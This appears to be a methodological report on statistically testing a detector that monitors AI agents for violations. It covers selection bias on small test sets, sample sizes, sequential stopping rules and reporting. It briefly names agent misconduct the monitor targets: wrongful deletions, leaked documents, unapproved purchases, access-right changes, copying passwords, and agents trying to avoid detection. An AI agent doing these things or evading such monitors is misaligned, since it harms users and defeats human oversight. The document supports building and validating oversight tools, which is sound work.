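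Trying many methods on the same small dataset and reporting only the best result can make a detector look better than it is. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, took one person's brain scans and reversed the labels in every other session, so that no method should have predicted them better than chance. He applied nearly 50 standard combinations of analysis settings. With all 12 sessions, accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who published only the best four-session result would have reported a false discovery.

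Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, separated the effect of a small test set from that of a small training set. They trained one classifier to tell people with depression from healthy people, and it was 61% accurate on a large test set. They then ran the same classifier on 1,000 random test sets of each of several sizes.

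| People in the test set | Range of accuracies | Chance of scoring 70% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% to 95% | 30% |
| 100 | 51% to 79% | 13% |

The errors went in both directions, but low scores are less likely to be published. This can explain why small studies reported accuracies of 80% or more, while 49 teams in an open competition on the same problem reached 60% to 65% on a large test set. When Flint and colleagues instead varied the training set and always tested on 300 people, they found no systematic error in the measured accuracy.

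Varoquaux points out another possible explanation besides selective publication. Larger studies often combine more varied patients and scanners, which could make diagnosis harder. But this can't explain the results on reversed labels, where there was nothing to diagnose.

### Evidence from language models

Prompt tuning inflates scores in the same way. *SPLICE* (2026) describes a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score best on validation data. In one experiment on classifying the sentiment of short texts, the chosen prompt raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on the validation data, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on separate test data.

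The loss is usually smaller. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 tuned prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation data, nine also improved on test data, and the other three each got one more test example wrong.

A small set can also hide real differences between detectors. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested detectors that check whether evidence supports a claim. Two versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracies on 120 held-out examples were 8.3 points apart.

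Large benchmarks reduce the winner's curse but don't remove it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 language model benchmarks were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and had 173 competing models, the estimate was 0.9 points. That is small compared with the leading score of 79.2%, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting 500 tasks to eight would make it roughly eight times larger.

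### A small set used once

A small test set gives imprecise scores, but its size alone doesn't bias them. Suppose the team fixes the detector, threshold and scenarios in advance, draws the scenarios at random, runs the test once and reports whatever it finds. A detector that is right 80% of the time will get a perfect score 17% of the time and five or fewer right 20% of the time. Over many such tests, its scores will average 80%.

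F1 is a ratio, so its average over many small test sets can differ slightly from its value on a large one. For a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, F1 averages 0.794 instead of 0.800 when each test set has four positive and four negative scenarios. Selection causes a much larger error.

Vabalas and colleagues used random noise, on which true accuracy is 50%, to confirm that small test sets don't have to bias measured accuracy. When they chose features and settings using all the data before cross-validation, measured accuracy was well above 50%, and some of the excess remained even with 1,000 samples. When they set test data aside from the start, measured accuracy averaged about 50% at every sample size from 20 to 1,000.

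A small set can also help a team choose a detector if the team measures that detector's performance on other data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose doing this repeatedly. They fix a shortlist of tuned prompts, split a fresh set of examples many times, and use one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other to score them. With eight scenarios, an even split would leave four for each job.

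*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) had enough tasks to choose a prompt using 24 of them and test it on 500 others about different topics. On those 500, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. Selection can't have inflated the gain on the 500 tasks, because none of them was used to choose the prompt.

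## How many scenarios are needed, and how should a test on eight be reported?

Rerunning the eight scenarios is enough to answer questions about that fixed set. A claim about live agents needs more scenarios, because more attempts at the same ones "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix" (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). The team can calculate how many it needs before writing any.

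### From tolerable errors to numbers of scenarios

The team first decides how many mistakes it can accept. Suppose it expects 10,000 sessions a month, with violations in 1% of them. A detector that misses 5% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of sessions without violations would miss five of the 100 violations and raise 99 false alarms. About half of its 194 alarms would be correct. If the team has time to check 200 alarms a month and can accept five misses, these error rates are reasonable limits.

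Misses can only happen on positive scenarios and false alarms only on negative ones, so each class needs its own sample size. In the earlier sample-size table, at 95% confidence and with no errors, showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 positive scenarios and showing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes 299 negative ones, or 358 in total. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 for showing that a model's rate of harmful answers is below 1%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection for vehicles, notes that such a number is a minimum, because any failure raises the sample size needed.

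A plan that allows no errors also rejects many good detectors. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 1% and its true false-positive rate is 0.2%, both a fifth of the limit. It gets all 358 scenarios right with probability 0.99^59 × 0.998^299, or 30%. Allowing an error or two in each class takes more scenarios but gives this detector a better chance:

| Errors allowed in each class | Positive scenarios | Negative scenarios | Total | Chance that this detector passes |
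|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 358 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 566 | 58% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 752 | 76% |

The last column is the binomial probability of making no more than the allowed number of errors at the detector's true rates. *Available Guardrails* (2026) recommends calculating this probability when planning a test and warns that the sample needed to make it high can grow rapidly when the true error rate is close to the limit.

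The team has to pick a row before it sees any results. In every row, a detector that exceeds either limit passes at most 5% of the time. Reporting both upper bounds with 95% confidence that both are correct makes a slightly stronger claim, which requires 72 positive and 368 negative scenarios with no errors.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios, prompts and repeats

As shown earlier, adding new scenarios makes the measured error rate more precise than repeating existing ones does, unless a new scenario costs much more than another run.

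Besides scenarios and runs, the wording of the detector's prompt can add variation. If each of N scenarios runs R times with each of V wordings, the variance is

S/N + P/V + I/(NV) + E/(NVR)

Here S is the variance between scenarios, P is the variance between wordings, I measures how much the effect of wording differs from scenario to scenario, and E is the variance between runs. The table uses made-up values for a detector that is wrong 10% of the time: S = 0.060, P = 0.001, I = 0.006 and E = 0.023.

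| Scenarios | Wordings | Runs of each | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 50 | 400 | 9.6 points |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 400 | 8.9 points |
| 80 | 5 | 1 | 400 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 400 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 3.5 points |

These figures apply to a claim about the detector under any reasonable wording of the prompt. A team that will deploy one fixed prompt doesn't need to test others, and 400 scenarios on that prompt would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

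In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested this kind of planning on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions within a subject explained 72.2% of the variance in the estimated score, differences between subjects explained 7.7%, and prompt wording explained 2.7%. Messing then simulated three ways of using the same number of calls. The first was to ask each question three times with one prompt, the second was to ask each question once, and the third was to use a pilot on 30 questions to decide whether to add questions, prompts or repeats.

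Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned allocation, depending on the budget. Most of that gap arises because three repeats leave room in the budget for only a third as many questions, which by itself multiplies the error by about √3, or 1.7. The planned allocation added new questions until none were left, then added prompts. At large budgets, its error was about half that of asking each question once, because the single-ask method couldn't improve after the questions ran out.

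On a safety benchmark, however, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance when Messing had three language models judge whether 141 answers were safe. Using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

If a single language model supplies the correct answers for all 358 scenarios, its blind spots will remain in the labels, and a bigger test can't remove them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows a similar effect when one judge rates several systems on a 0-to-5 scale. The judge's bias toward some systems stays in the result however many items it rates. On one benchmark, two judges rating 30 items were as reliable as one judge rating 77. Averaging the team's own detector with other judges would answer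 a different question, because the detector is what is being tested.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found cases where more repeats were better than more items. They simulated a benchmark of 128 items with a fixed budget of 1,536 calls to a judge, to find out which of two ways of collecting four votes gives the less variable result.

| Items sampled | Repeats | Wrong choice, similar items | Wrong choice, mixed items |
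|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| 32 | 4 | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 16 | 2.1% | 12.7% |

Eight items with 16 repeats did best when the items were nearly alike, and 32 items with four repeats did best when they varied. The reason is that Feng and colleagues' comparison multiplies pairs of verdicts, and part of the noise in those products falls with the square of the number of repeats. They were not estimating accuracy, which is an average of right and wrong verdicts and has no such term. Run-to-run disagreement is also calculated from pairs of verdicts, so a team that wants to measure it needs at least two runs per scenario and may benefit from more.

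Repeats also matter more when the agent runs afresh each time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in agents' scores was noise between runs of the same configuration. A team can save money by repeating only the unstable scenarios. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-control agents, ran 19 of its 42 tasks once and spent 92 attempts on the 23 tasks with the most variable scores. The overall score from these 111 attempts varied less than the score from 126 attempts spread evenly across the tasks. Each task still counted equally, so the extra attempts didn't distort the average. Additional repeats eventually add little, even for an unstable scenario. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little benefit beyond about 20 to 50 repeats of a prompt.

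Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, which is a sensible start for the team's detector. Any scenario whose verdict changes between runs should get more runs, and the rest of the budget should go to new scenarios.

### Where the new scenarios come from

The 299 negative scenarios are easier to find than the 59 positive ones because most logged sessions contain no violation. The team can draw negatives at random from its logs and have someone confirm that the agent followed its instructions. If 1% of sessions contain a violation, a reviewer would have to read about 5,900 random sessions to find 59 positives. Taking violations from the detector's own alarms would be quicker, but it would leave out every violation the detector misses and push measured recall towards 100%. User complaints, incident reports and a different kind of detector are better sources, though each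 will reveal some kinds of violation more readily than others.

The mix of cases in the test will rarely match live use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests weighting each class of case by how often it should occur in operation. Suppose the detector errs on 10% of sessions with file deletions and on none of the others. If those sessions make up half of the test and a fifth of live use, the raw error rate is 5% and the weighted rate is 2%. Weighting can't correct for kinds of session that the test leaves out.

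If the 59 positive scenarios belong to only 12 families and the detector misses none, a cautious calculation uses 12 instead of 59, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 22%. The team should therefore look for new families before writing variations of existing ones, and keep whole families out of development.

The test also needs difficult negatives, innocent sessions that look like violations. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a detector of attacks on language models raised no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions but did worse on harmless questions in the same format as an attack. The public test XSTest has 250 safe prompts that a crude filter might block, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses them to check a safety filter when the model underneath it changes. The false-positive rate on difficult negatives should have its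 own line in the results, because mixing them with random sessions gives a rate that describes neither group.

A panel of language models used to label these scenarios can be less careful than it looks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a panel of three judges that all had to approve an exam question before it was accepted. Two of them approved 99% and 92% of the questions and the third approved 36%, so the third made nearly all the decisions. The developers replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate mistakes. The team could test its labellers in a similar way, by inserting a known violation into a transcript without one and checking whether the labeller flags it.

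### A sealed set and a fixed stopping rule

The team should set aside the final scenarios, write down what counts as a pass, and test on them only once. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) follows such a rule. Before writing any code, the developer of a detector for computing errors set a target of catching at least 90% of one type. It caught 304 of 400, or 76%, and the paper reports a failure. The plan should also cover broken runs. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) counted technical failures as the worst possible result, as decided beforehand, and also reported a missed target. A detector test can likewise count unreadable replies as errors.

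Testing in stages can reduce the number of scenarios needed, but checking for a pass at each stage gives a detector extra chances to pass by luck. Suppose a detector misses exactly 5% of violations, and a team will accept it with no misses in 59 scenarios, at most one miss in 93, or at most two in 124. Each rule alone has a false-pass rate of at most 5%. If the team applies the rules in turn as it adds scenarios, the detector passes 9.3% of the time.

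A slightly stricter plan fixes this. The detector passes if it catches all of the first 72 violations. If it doesn't, the team extends the test to 98 violations, and the detector passes if it misses only one in total. A detector with a 5% miss rate passes 4.98% of the time, and one with a 1% miss rate passes 76% of the time. Testing the 1% detector takes about 85 positive scenarios on average.

Some methods let the team check after every scenario. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes, which work like a running score that doesn't tend to grow if the detector breaks the limit. For a 5% limit on misses and a detector that the team hopes misses 1%, the rule is:

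1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each violation the detector catches, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042.
3. After each miss, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Pass the detector if the score reaches 20.

If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which equals 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. A detector with no misses passes after 73 positive scenarios, and one with an early miss needs 113. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general bound that also allows checking at any time. That bound does not use the fact that errors are rare, so the same claim would take about 1,220 clean scenarios.

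*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials it removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores very little. It is designed to stop less readily when the measured rate is below 1%, because a rare event may not have happened yet. It has no such safeguard near 100%, so a team testing a nearly perfect detector should record errors as 1 and correct verdicts as 0 to make the safeguard apply.

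Stopping a test early can also miss some kinds of case. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished comparisons of AI agents to see how soon a partial run reliably reached the full run's conclusion. One benchmark needed 15% of its tasks and another 90%. Huang's rules require some tasks from every group and allow the answer "unresolved". The team's plan should do both and set a maximum number of scenarios. If the team changes the detector partway through, it has to start again with new scenarios.

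### The case for a small test

If a specialist needs a day to write a scenario, writing 358 would take one person nearly a year and a half of working days. A team with an early prototype shouldn't spend that long, especially since a prototype with a 30% error rate has a 94% chance of failing at least one of the first eight scenarios.

A single failure can also settle whether a detector meets an absolute requirement, which no number of passes could do. If the detector must always flag an agent that copies passwords out of a system, one confirmed miss shows that it doesn't meet the requirement, and the team can read the transcript to find out why. Canale and Soulis's small bench similarly revealed an agent that their program often missed because of timing.

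One failure is much weaker evidence about the error rate. On eight scenarios, a single error is about 1.7 times as likely if the true rate is 5% as if it is 2.5%, and a clean record is about 1.2 times as likely at 2.5% as at 5%. Neither result should change anyone's mind much. On larger tests, a clean record can be the stronger evidence. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts and finds that no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure.

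The best argument for a small test is that well-chosen scenarios can provide far more evidence than random ones. In an example by Kaur, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed attack cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting that much evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a team would have to measure the rates for its own scenarios. It could start by running deliberately poor detectors on its eight scenarios. If a rule that looks for the word "delete" also gets all eight right, passing them is very weak evidence that a detector works.

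### A model report

Published results often omit details that readers need. Anand found that fewer than a quarter of 628 papers on language model evaluation stated whether the researchers had run the test more than once. Error bars can also mislead if they reflect only the variation between reruns. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 computing tasks, appear to separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

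*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), which claims a 100% score on a test of phone-using agents, has better reporting rules. The researchers froze the agent's version, used only fresh runs, calculated intervals over both tasks and runs, and listed how results changed on each task.

A report on the eight scenarios could read as follows, with invented details where the example has left them open:

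> The team tested version 20 of its detector on eight scenarios. The detector caught 4 of 4 violations (recall 1.00, exact 95% interval 0.40 to 1.00) and raised no false alarms on 4 innocent scenarios (false-positive rate 0, interval 0 to 0.60). Precision was 1.00 (0.40 to 1.00) with violations in half the scenarios, and F1 was 1.00 (0.57 to 1.00). All intervals count each scenario once and treat the scenarios as random draws, which they were not. The detector read one saved transcript of each scenario 50 times, at its normal temperature, with caching off and a new seed for each run. The verdict on each transcript never changed. For these eight transcripts, the average chance that two runs differ has a 95% upper bound of 1.5%. Two engineers wrote the scenarios from past incidents. The violations are a wrongful deletion, a leaked document, an unapproved purchase and a change of access rights.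 One innocent scenario includes a deletion that the user asked for. Two other people labelled all eight without seeing the verdicts and agreed on every one. A rule that looks for the word "delete" got four of the eight right. The team tried 20 versions of the prompt on 30 other scenarios from different families. Only version 20 ran on these eight, and the team replaced no scenarios afterwards. No replies were unreadable; the plan would have counted any as errors. The team does not claim to know the detector's error rate in live use, its precision when violations are rare, or how it handles other kinds of violation or agents that try to avoid detection. It will use this result to choose version 20 for a larger test. Until then, a person will review every alarm before anyone stops an agent.

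A one-sentence summary could say that the detector was right on all eight hand-written scenarios, four of them violations, in each of 50 runs, and that the 95% interval for recall is 40% to 100%.
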